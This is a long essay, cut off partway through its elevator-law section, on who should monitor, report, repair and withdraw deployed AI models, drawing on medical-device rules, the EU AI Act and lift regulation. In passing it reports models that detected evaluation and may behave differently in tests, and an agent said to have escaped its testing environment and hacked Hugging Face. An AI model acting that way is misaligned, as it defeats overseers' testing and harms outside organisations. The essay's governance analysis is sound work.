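# Who Owes Continuing Maintenance Duties for Deployed AI Models

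## The companies behind a deployed model and the work of keeping it safe

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question or a doctor's letter, into an output. A company sets those numbers by training the model on data, and then releases it. The model may stay in use long afterwards inside products its maker has never seen, where it can begin to fail. A maintenance duty is an obligation to deal with such failures by monitoring the model after release, reporting faults, warning users, repairing the model or withdrawing it.

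Who owes that duty is unsettled. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), major regulations and standards usually give primary responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI systems. That description covers nearly every company in the industry and leaves open which of them must act on a given fault.

### Four roles

The developer is the organisation that trained the original model and first released it. A fine-tuner trains someone else's model further, usually on a narrower set of examples, to make it better at one kind of work. A host runs a model on its servers and sells access to it, whether or not it trained the model. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work and under its own authority, such as a bank that uses one to screen loan applications. A person chatting with a model at home has none of these roles.

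Composer 2, a model for writing software, shows how the roles divide in practice. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, started with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on a large body of text that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the score for each attempt guides the next change to its parameters. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), that Cursor accesses the model through the servers of another company, Fireworks AI. So Moonshot is the developer, Cursor the fine-tuner and Fireworks the host, and a software firm whose staff write code with Composer 2 is a deployer. Moonshot was responding to reports about which model Composer 2 was built on, and a customer could easily have been unaware of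 this.

The labels describe what a company does with a particular model, so one company can hold several at once. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to chart the links between some 9,700 organisations, and describes overlapping roles as common. OpenAI does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot. Some cloud companies rent out servers, train models and sell applications. A company can also move from one role into another. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, points out that a deployer who fine-tunes a model thereby acts as a developer further down the chain.

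Writers use different terms for these companies, so a claim that "the deployer" is responsible can mean different things. The EU AI Act's main term is "provider", which means whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Both the original developer and a fine-tuner can fit that definition. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model and "user" for the bank or hospital that works with it.

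Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge is split among the companies, which any allocation of duties has to take into account. Developers know their model's limits and its known ways of failing, but they do not know how others will use it. The firms that adapt the model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they shape it for the settings where harm occurs. The organisation at the end of the chain understands its own use best but may never hear of flaws that someone upstream has already found. Some risks belong to no single company because they arise only when one firm's component interacts with another's. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) explains that the components affect one another, while each party may be unable to see or control the others' parts.

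### Why a model needs upkeep

An intact copy of a model's parameter file will hold the same numbers in ten years as it does today, whereas elevator cables fray and boiler plates corrode.

Chen and Das (2023), in *AI Maintenance*, compare maintaining AI to maintaining a car. Testing and debugging a model correspond to a garage inspection, an alert about abnormal behaviour to a dashboard warning light, a model update to a repair, and hardening a model against difficult conditions to fitting winter tyres. Chen and Das also note that a model can break again after a successful fix, so a single inspection is never enough.

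The comparison with car maintenance describes the routine of upkeep well but the causes of failure poorly. Brake pads wear out on each car separately, and mileage predicts the wear fairly well. A model goes wrong because something around it has changed, or because someone has found a flaw that was there from the start. Identical copies can therefore be safe in one hospital and dangerous in another. But a flaw in the parameters is present in every copy, much like a design defect in a line of cars.

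Changed inputs are the best-documented cause of declining performance in deployed models. Engineers use the term "drift" for a shift in a model's performance or behaviour over time. *Drift Happens* (2026) found that performance got worse as the gap between training and use widened, across several subject areas and kinds of model. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinical AI often loses accuracy after release as patient populations and diagnostic codes change. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for detecting shifts in data, gives an ageing population and evolving medical guidelines as examples of slow change, and warns that the resulting decline may go unnoticed until somebody revises the model.

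*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared maintenance policies over nine yearly periods, from 2010 to 2018. Without maintenance, the model gradually became worse after 2012 at distinguishing between two kinds of cases, and regular retraining recovered much of the loss. Intervening only when drift crossed a threshold kept most of the benefit of regular retraining at about a quarter of the cost, with one retraining and two smaller adjustments in nine years. These results come from a narrow predictive model, and a large language model reading letters may degrade at a different rate.

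A model can also turn out to have been faulty all along. Developers now commonly test models before release, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, explains why these tests miss faults. They mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Some models have even detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests. Faults that tests miss can surface without any drift, once enough people use the model or one user triggers them.

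Then there are the suppliers, who go on changing the product after the customer has bought it.

### Three layers of change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release into three layers: the model, the system around it, and the surface people use to reach it.

At the model layer, someone changes the parameters, either by further training or by quantisation, which means storing the numbers at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. For example, customers of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, could request a model by the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 onwards. Over nineteen months, that name referred to ten successive releases, so a customer whose software never changed was using a different model by the end.

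The system layer includes everything around the parameters that shapes the result: standing instructions (the system prompt), safety filters, the documents the system looks up, and the rules that route a request to one model or another. Changing the instructions alone can have a large effect. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, had the same 23 language models sort 20 invented referral letters into five grades of urgency in two rounds, one with brief instructions and one with detailed ones. With the detailed instructions, the weaker models improved considerably, and the variance in accuracy between models fell about fivefold. A careless edit to the instructions could presumably undo these gains.

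Surface-layer changes affect which version of a model a person uses, and where. A company's public chatbot may run a different version, with different instructions and filters, than the one outside software reaches through the company's API (the connection through which programs call one another). A doctor who tests a worrying case in the chatbot may therefore learn little about a hospital tool that uses the API. Abraham and Bucknall also count switching models in the middle of a conversation as a surface-layer change.

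Companies that host models add more ways for a model's behaviour to change. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own API serves without them. Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq, which runs the same parameters, does not. When a company makes a change that affects behaviour without disclosing it publicly, this is a silent update, and the deployer has a new system without knowing it.

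### Five tasks

The work of keeping a deployed model safe consists of watching, reporting, warning, repairing and withdrawing. These tasks require different information and different powers, so it is risky to speak of "maintenance" as one job with one owner.

Monitoring means collecting evidence about how the model performs in use and comparing it with how it should perform. Crashes and slow responses are easy to count, but checking whether the answers were right is harder because someone has to find out what happened afterwards, such as whether the borrower repaid or the patient fell ill.

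Reporting a fault means telling someone with the standing to act on it, such as a supplier or a public authority. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Companies seem to disclose few incidents voluntarily. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them. The study looked at what companies tell investors, so it would not capture a confidential report to a regulator.

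Warnings are meant to let people at risk and those who rely on the model protect themselves before anyone has a fix. A developer that discovers a weakness in its model can warn every customer. NTIA wanted developers to tell deployers about intended uses and deployers to tell developers about actual effects.

Repairing covers anything that removes or reduces the fault, such as retraining, rewriting the instructions, adding a filter, or going back to an earlier version. Withdrawing means taking the model out of use, at one site or everywhere. Even a planned retirement may not happen everywhere at once. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired its model Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

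### A hospital example, and the gap between duty and ability

Suppose developer A trains a general language model, and firm B fine-tunes it to sort hospital referrals by urgency. Host D serves B's version from its data centre, and hospital C uses it to decide which patients its specialists see first. The model works well for a year, then begins to under-rate urgent cases in older patients, who wait weeks for appointments they needed within days.

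The case is invented, but its parts are realistic. Specialist clinics in most health systems receive patients by referral, and someone has to read the letters and rank them. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis of the use of natural language* describes this manual work as slow and variable, and reports growing interest in automating it as backlogs increase. In Roberts's test, the best models matched the agreed view of four rheumatologists on 18 of 20 letters. When the four judged the letters separately, they all chose the same grade only half the time. Even with detailed instructions, some models still rated cases as less urgent than the specialists had, and Roberts recommends continuous audit for that error. The test used constructed letters from one centre, so it cannot establish how such a tool would perform on real ones.

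AI triage may work less well for older patients. *AI Triage in Primary Care* notes that development datasets often contain too few of them. Triage by staff can also fail older patients. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, examined 418,025 emergency department stays at one American centre, where staff had graded patients on a standard urgency scale. Among patients aged 80 and over, the rate of death or early admission to intensive care was 1.96 times what the same grades implied for adults under 65. A model trained on such grades could well learn to make the same error.

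Nobody can tell from a slightly odd waiting list what went wrong at hospital C. Perhaps the district has aged, or local doctors have adopted a new letter template that puts age and frailty where the model gives them little weight. Perhaps B shortened the instructions, or D lowered the numerical precision to save money. A's original model may also have had a blind spot about illness in old age that became visible only once enough elderly patients had passed through.

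At the workshops behind the NIST report, some participants asked who is responsible for fixing incidents, and others asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" It helps to keep these questions separate because the company responsible may not be the one able to act. A duty is what a company ought to do. It is legal if a statute, a contract or a court imposes it, and moral if the company ought to act whether or not any law requires it. A company's ability to act depends on its access, skill and money.

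Reed and colleagues observe that regulation normally holds people responsible for risks they can foresee and control, and so assumes that the same party can do both. In the hospital case, these abilities are divided among the parties. C can compare the model's ratings with what later happened to its patients, and it can go back to sorting letters by hand immediately, but it probably cannot retrain anything. B has the fine-tuning data and the skill to retrain, but will learn about the missed cases only if C tells it. D knows precisely what it changed on its servers, but cannot recognise a patient the model has rated too low. A could look for the blind spot and warn every other firm that has built on its model, but it may never have heard of hospital C.

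Lack of ability is a weaker excuse when a company could have obtained the ability by contract. When C signed its contract, it could have insisted on notice of every change and the right to return to an earlier version, and a law could require it to do so. But no contract will give a hospital the knowledge that A gained in training the model. A company can also have an ability without having agreed to use it. D could switch the model off within minutes, but it may have promised nothing to C, let alone to C's patients.

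## The view that the developer keeps the duty, and the medical device precedent

The simplest answer to the hospital's problem is for the company that built the model to keep maintaining it. There are good reasons to want this, and regulators have run a roughly similar scheme for decades for pacemakers, scanners and other medical devices.

### The case for the developer

A developer holds the training records, past test results and earlier versions of its model. An engineer tracing a fault to its origin may need all of them, and hospital C has none. Even firm B probably knows little about how developer A made the model.

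The developer is also best placed to fix a fault in the original parameters. A can correct it once and offer the corrected model to every customer. Without A, each hospital would have to invent its own workaround, perhaps an extra instruction telling the model to take frailty seriously, and some workarounds would be bad.

A can also fund upkeep more easily because it earns something from much of the use of its model. It can build the cost into the price and spread it over all its customers. If A keeps the revenue while patients bear the harm from the model's mistakes, it has less reason to look for those mistakes.

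Perhaps the best argument is that a developer can spot rare faults that a single hospital would miss. Suppose the triage tool badly misjudges one letter in 2,000, and each hospital gives it 200 letters a month. A single hospital will see the fault about once every ten months, and its staff will probably put it down to bad luck. A company that hears from 300 such hospitals will see it about thirty times a month, which is often enough to notice what the letters have in common.

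A lot depends on whether the company hears from them. A developer that sells a model through its own service can observe some of the use directly, but when other firms host and adapt the model, the developer learns only what they send back. In the hospital case, these arguments point partly to A and partly to B, which sells the triage tool to the hospitals. The case for the developer keeping the duty is strongest when one company trains the model, hosts it and sells the finished product.

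### How device law divides the work

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and device law makes the manufacturer responsible for most of the work after a device is sold.

Surveillance begins with reports of harm, which manufacturers must make under Part 803 of the FDA's regulations. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises these rules, which date from 1995. A manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries involving its device, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, but only five if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The duty applies even when the cause may be poor design, bad labelling or user error.

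Hospitals have a smaller duty than manufacturers. They must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they need not report a malfunction that causes neither. The manufacturer therefore receives reports of deaths and serious injuries from many hospitals, as the argument about rare faults requires.

Under Part 806, a manufacturer that corrects a device or removes it from use to reduce a health risk must report this to the FDA. It must also keep records of the corrections it decides not to report. The FDA uses the word "recall" for corrections as well as returns, so a company can recall a scanner by issuing a software patch while the machine stays where it is.

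Scattered reports are not enough to answer some questions, such as whether an implant fails more often after several years. Under Part 822, the FDA can order manufacturers to study certain devices in use, such as those whose failure would probably have serious consequences for health. The manufacturer proposes a plan, carries out the study once the FDA has approved the plan, and submits the results.

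This scheme makes the manufacturer responsible for most of the reporting, warning, repair and withdrawal, but it requires less monitoring. Unless the FDA orders a study, the system relies mostly on people noticing problems and complaining. *From Bench to Bedside* quotes draft FDA guidance from 2025 under which makers of AI devices "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". The draft is not binding, but it suggests that the agency sees the gap in monitoring.

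The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also places the duty on the manufacturer but demands more initiative. The manufacturer must actively gather data on its device throughout the device's life. It must report serious incidents, as well as any statistically significant rise in lesser incidents that could upset the balance between the device's benefits and its risks. The rule on trends suits AI well, because a model that becomes slightly worse for thousands of people may never produce one incident that looks serious. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft on AI devices, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), is also written for manufacturers.

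### What the records on AI devices contain

The American records are public, so researchers have checked how this works for AI. Babic and colleagues studied 823 AI devices that reached the market through 510(k), the FDA's most common route, which relies on a device's similarity to one already on sale. They linked these devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%.

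Neither product is necessarily worse than the others, since their makers may just be more conscientious about reporting. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports. A small number of reports doesn't show that a device is safe either. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

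The reports also lack basic details. None gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date. Of the reports, 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices generally. Two reports recorded a death, but neither gave any reason to blame the device. When a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment, the manufacturer reported an injury and then traced the error to a human analyst.

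Better form-filling would fix some of this, but not the mismatch between reports about individual patients and faults that appear only across many of them. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly, since its estimate implies a 20% chance of that. But if it gives the same estimate for a hundred patients and only 30 of them are ill, its estimates are far too high, and no single patient's record will show this. A single record also can't show that error rates differ by age or race.

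Hospital C has this kind of problem. Each case in which an elderly patient waited too long is, on its own, a debatable judgement about a letter. The pattern appears only when someone compares the grades with what later happened to the patients, which Part 803 does not require. Babic and colleagues also imagine a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. Those doctors have no reason to report a malfunction, so the manufacturer may never learn that its product has failed.

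Recalls show what manufacturers did about faults, rather than what people told them. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled, several more than once. Of the 182 recall events, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 43% came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all devices that took the same route to market.

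When the study ended, 108 of the recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them for more than three years. A recall may be unresolved only because its paperwork is unfinished, but a legal duty to repair evidently does not guarantee that recalls are resolved quickly.

The evidence is mixed on whether devices that had better testing before release need fewer recalls. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled, and got a much weaker result. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had 1.39 times the rate of recall of other devices at any given time, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52. They describe this as an association, but the interval includes 1,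 so their data are compatible with no difference.

Another count, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for devices without AI. These lower rates don't establish that AI devices are safer, because under-reporting lowers both figures, and lowers them further for AI if its mistakes are harder to notice. A recall usually starts when someone discovers a fault, so the recall studies also miss most faults that nobody reports.

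Lee and colleagues also could not count repairs made through software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. There may be many such updates. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had received new software versions. Some of those updates presumably added features, and others must have fixed faults.

Under-reporting also makes it hard to compare manufacturers. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that large listed companies have bigger compliance departments and more customers to notice faults.

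The device system is good evidence that a law can make manufacturers across a whole industry responsible for upkeep, but much weaker evidence that they then know how their products are performing. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report quarterly on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device, and check whether similar patients get similar results. They concede that conditions can change without the manufacturer's knowledge. The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, proposes that manufacturers periodically retest devices on existing data, while registries outside their control pool results from many health systems and flag adverse trends.

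### Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies a similar scheme to what it calls high-risk systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as identifying people from their biometric data, and AI in some products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices. The provider has the duties. In the hospital case, the provider is most naturally B, because B supplies the triage tool under its own name.

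The current text of Article 72, on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, must look at how the system interacts with other AI. This monitoring must be proportionate to the risk. A provider that already runs a surveillance system under EU device law can build the AI checks into that system.

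Under Article 72, the data "may be provided by deployers" or may come from other sources. So B would have to seek out evidence about older patients, which American device law does not ordinarily require, but it would still depend on hospital C or another source to learn what happened to them.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. In the consolidated text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these include incidents in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

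That is broader than the American test because it covers indirect harm, such as a patient's deterioration on a waiting list, and does not require the grade to count as a malfunction. If the tool consistently under-rates older people, B might also have to report that as unlawful discrimination, though B's lawyer would surely disagree.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's guide to the draft guidance on Article 73, explains that the provider's reporting obligations pass to the deployer if the deployer cannot reach the provider, for instance because the provider has not replied within 24 hours. A hospital could therefore have to report on behalf of a company that has ceased trading.

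In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes that providers must now report serious incidents directly to the Commission's AI Office when that office has exclusive authority over a high-risk system. According to the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this authority covers AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both, with exceptions such as sectors that have their own supervisors. This fits the developer view fairly well, because a company that makes both the model and the product answers to one regulator for both. B's tool, which is built on another company's model, would normally stay under a national authority.

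### When the two articles apply

Accounts of the July amendments often make it sound as if the EU has postponed all its rules for high-risk systems. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), for example, gives December 2027 as the starting date for rules on certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those in regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which announced its draft guidance on incidents, had given August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73.

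Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, the regulation's general date of application. The amended Article 113 delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, apart from one paragraph, and Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX.

Although the two articles are in force, they will probably have little practical effect until the rules they depend on also apply. The rules in Section 1 of Chapter III, which determine which systems are high-risk, do not take effect until 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The same delay applies to Section 2, which sets the requirements against which a provider must monitor its system, and Section 3, which sets the deployer's duties, including its duty to tell the provider about incidents. An authority that tried to enforce Article 72 today would first have to show that a system was high-risk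 under rules that do not yet apply.

Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. Under the amended Article 111, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully on the market before that date, the provider can keep supplying units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The exemption is awkward for maintenance because a provider that redesigns an ageing system to fix a fault may become subject to the whole Act, including the monitoring duty it would avoid by leaving the system alone. Device surveillance would still apply to a triage tool that counts as a medical device.

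The amendments also gave providers more freedom over how they monitor. Lawmakers removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. Instead, the Commission must issue guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

### Duties on developers of general-purpose models

Articles 72 and 73 would not normally apply to A, which makes a general-purpose model and has never sold a triage tool. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with heavier duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) describes these as models with very advanced capabilities that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Their providers must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents to the Commission.

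A voluntary code of practice describes these duties in more detail. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that, under Commitment 9 of the code's safety and security chapter, developers agree to do the following throughout a model's life: track and document information about serious incidents, report it "without undue delay" and take corrective action. The same chapter commits them to monitor models after release for signs that a systemic risk is no longer acceptable. Developers can comply with the Act in other ways, but the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance.

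If A's model counts as one with systemic risk, A already owes duties that continue after release, but these concern grave harm. A would have to report a death once it knew enough to connect the death with the model. The code does not require A to measure how well hospitals sort their letters.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, fine companies that withhold it, and evaluate a model directly if the answers are inadequate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that it can also require a provider to take a model off the market.

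Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent those requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models about their duties. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. Around the same time, the office opened a channel for downstream firms to report problems, so B can now turn to the office if A will not answer its questions.

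In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the requests included "monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests, which went to both companies, to incidents in which their models had broken into outside organisations. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that it excludes testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

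Two American states also require developers to report incidents, again only in the gravest cases. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of models trained with the most computing power 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophe, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours. Neither law seems likely to make A report that a referral tool built on its model had become worse for older patients.

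### Whether a model without a purpose can have a maintenance duty

Device law depends heavily on what a product is for. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) gives the example of software that transcribes a doctor's notes, which would probably fall outside the FDA's oversight. If the same software began to suggest diagnoses, the FDA could regulate those functions as a medical device. American device reporting rules also define a malfunction by purpose, as a failure to perform as intended, and the AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose.

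A's model has no such purpose. It writes poems and computer code, and B uses it to grade referral letters. Critics of the developer view can fairly ask what A is supposed to monitor. To track accuracy in every use, A would need records of outcomes from organisations it has no dealings with. Much of that information is confidential, and A has no good claim to it.

This seems to be a sound objection to making A responsible for accuracy in each use. Device law does not help A's critics or customers answer it, because the precedent concerns the manufacturer of a finished product with a stated use. In the hospital case, that description fits B far better than A.

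The objection leaves other duties in place. A steel company that discovers a bad batch can warn its buyers without knowing what they are building. A can likewise warn its customers if it learns that the model tends to overlook information near the end of a long document. It can say which versions are affected and how long it will keep supplying them, and it can offer a corrected version. A can do all this without knowing about referral letters, and B, which does know about them, can work out what the flaw means for patients.

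EU law can impose duties on developers without relying on a model's stated purpose. The European Commission can consider a general-purpose model's capabilities when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. Its guidance on AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence, mentions a model's autonomy and tool use as factors that can be decisive.

The July amendments give a more specific example. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse. According to the preamble to the European Union regulation, the ban can cover a general system not intended for this purpose if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others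 report, including ways around its safeguards. How the provider released the system partly determines which corrections are reasonable.

This is a maintenance duty on a general system, and it works because lawmakers defined the harm and did not need to define the use. But they had to define the harm in advance, and few harms are as easy to specify. For example, lawmakers are unlikely to write a prohibition on slightly underrating the urgency of referrals for people over 80.

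Under the AI Act, the provider decides what a product is for, but the definition of intended purpose also covers the provider's sales materials and promotional statements. If A's sales staff told hospitals that the model was ideal for sorting referrals, A could hardly claim afterwards that it had sold a tool with no particular purpose. But the rule also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a developer that says little about what its model is good for owes less than one that is candid about it, even if both know that hospitals are among their customers.

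## The view that the deployer owes the duty, and the elevator precedent

On the view that the deployer owes the maintenance duty, Hospital C's decision to let the model rank its patients matters more than who trained the model. Because it made that decision, the hospital can't stay vague about what the model is for, the way a developer can. Similarly, building owners are already responsible for maintaining elevators that they did not build and could not repair themselves.

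### The organisation on the spot

The danger from a general-purpose model depends heavily on how people use it. If C used the triage tool only to send letters to the right department, a mistake might delay a patient by a day or two. C chose instead to have it judge urgency, and C decides how closely a nurse checks the grades. C can change both choices without altering the model.

C also sees how the model performs where it is used. A model that works in one place can fail in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. After some improvements, Claude did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, ordered live fish and gave away a PlayStation. The people in that office could hardly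 have missed these failures, whereas a developer looking only at its own offices would have thought the problem mostly solved.

C can also act faster than A. C can stop using the tool this afternoon without knowing whether the fault lies in A's parameters, B's instructions or D's servers. A would have to think harder before withdrawing a model that thousands of other customers rely on, most of them perhaps without trouble.

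A patient who waited too long also knows which hospital kept her waiting, but she has probably never heard of A, B or D. If her claim depended on working out which of them caused the fault, it might never succeed.

Reed and colleagues take a moderate version of this position. They would keep the regulated organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, but would have regulators consider how much developers and adapters also shaped the risk. They think it wrong to put the whole burden on any one party, because that party would then be responsible for matters outside its knowledge and control.

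Elevator law deals with part of this worry by not expecting owners to repair anything. They have to make sure that somebody competent does.

### Owner, mechanic, manufacturer and inspector

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for elevators, A17.1, which states and cities adopt into law. According to *Mandatory Maintenance*, an article in the trade magazine Elevator World, the code gained significant new maintenance and record-keeping requirements in 2000. Every American and Canadian jurisdiction now follows an edition that requires a "maintenance control program" for both old and new elevators.

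The Illinois State Fire Marshal's *Maintenance Control Program*, a notice quoting the 2007 edition, states that the owner must have a maintenance control programme, which is a written schedule of examinations, tests, cleaning and repairs. The intervals depend on the elevator's age, wear, design, use and surroundings, so a busy elevator in a damp car park should get more visits than a quiet one in an office. If a defective part directly affects safety, the elevator must stay out of service until someone has adjusted, repaired or replaced the part.

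Only elevator personnel may do this work, and most owners employ none. In *Maintenance Control Program*, Guadamuz (2020), writing as Missouri's deputy chief elevator inspector, told owners that they were responsible for the programme but noted that they normally hire elevator companies to manage the documents. The manufacturer has a much smaller role. The maintenance schedule for certain electronic safety devices must take account of the manufacturer's recommendations, but the code does not require the manufacturer to track the elevator throughout its life, as device law requires a pacemaker's manufacturer to do.

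In New York City, the owner of a passenger elevator must have a contract with an approved agency for repairs and maintenance, under *Section 28-304.1* and the provisions that follow it in the New York City Administrative Code. The owner must also have the elevator inspected every year by an approved agency unaffiliated with the maintenance company, according to the NYC Department of Buildings' *Elevator Compliance* page. Independent agencies carry out an annual no-load safety test and a test at full load and speed every five years.

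The owner has 90 days to correct the defects inspectors find. An owner who has not corrected them and filed the paperwork within 104 days faces a penalty of $1,000 for a residential building or $3,000 for any other building. Until the end of 2021, private inspectors did the periodic inspections on the city's behalf, but since then the NYC Department of Buildings has required owners to arrange them.

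The department reports that the most common elevator violations typically result from failure to maintain the equipment, and that it issues them when tests find defects. The tests evidently catch some neglect, but a ranking of violations doesn't measure how many accidents the system prevents.

Britain's Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998 (LOLER) place the duty on the lift's owner or whoever else is responsible for its safe operation at work. The Health and Safety Executive's leaflet *Thorough examination and testing of lifts* (2008) explains that this "dutyholder" must maintain the lift and have a competent person examine it thoroughly. They must do so at least every six months if the lift ever carries people and every twelve if it carries only loads, unless a competent person has drawn up a different schedule based on the risks.

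The examiner can be an employee but must be independent enough to be objective. HSE's *Thorough examinations and inspections of lifting equipment* advises against using the person who does the routine maintenance, because they would be assessing their own work. If the examiner reports a serious defect, the dutyholder breaks the law by keeping the lift in use. If there is a risk of serious injury, the examiner must also send the report to the authorities.

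LOLER applies to lifts that people use at work. For a lift used only by shoppers, the business has a more general duty to protect the public. HSE's *Passenger lifts and escalators* suggests that a routine similar to LOLER's may be a reasonable way to meet that duty, and that insurers may demand one anyway.

Two further British rules would suit AI. The dutyholder must have the lift examined again after substantial changes to it, and after a major change in operating conditions that is likely to affect it. In the hospital case, running the model at lower numerical precision on D's servers would be a change to the model, and the ageing of the district's population would be a change in its operating conditions.

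### *Rogers v. Dorchester Associates*

In July 1970, Adele Rogers, who was 71, was stepping into the self-service elevator of her Manhattan apartment building when the door began to close. She put her hand on its rubber edge, which should have made the door retract. It kept closing and knocked her to the floor, fracturing her pelvis in two places.

Rogers sued the building's owner, its manager and the Otis Elevator Company, which maintained the nine elevators for $1,310 a month. An Otis examiner checked them two or three times a week. The building's staff had instructions to shut down a faulty elevator and leave the repair to Otis. Another tenant testified that the door had failed to retract many times in the six months before the accident.

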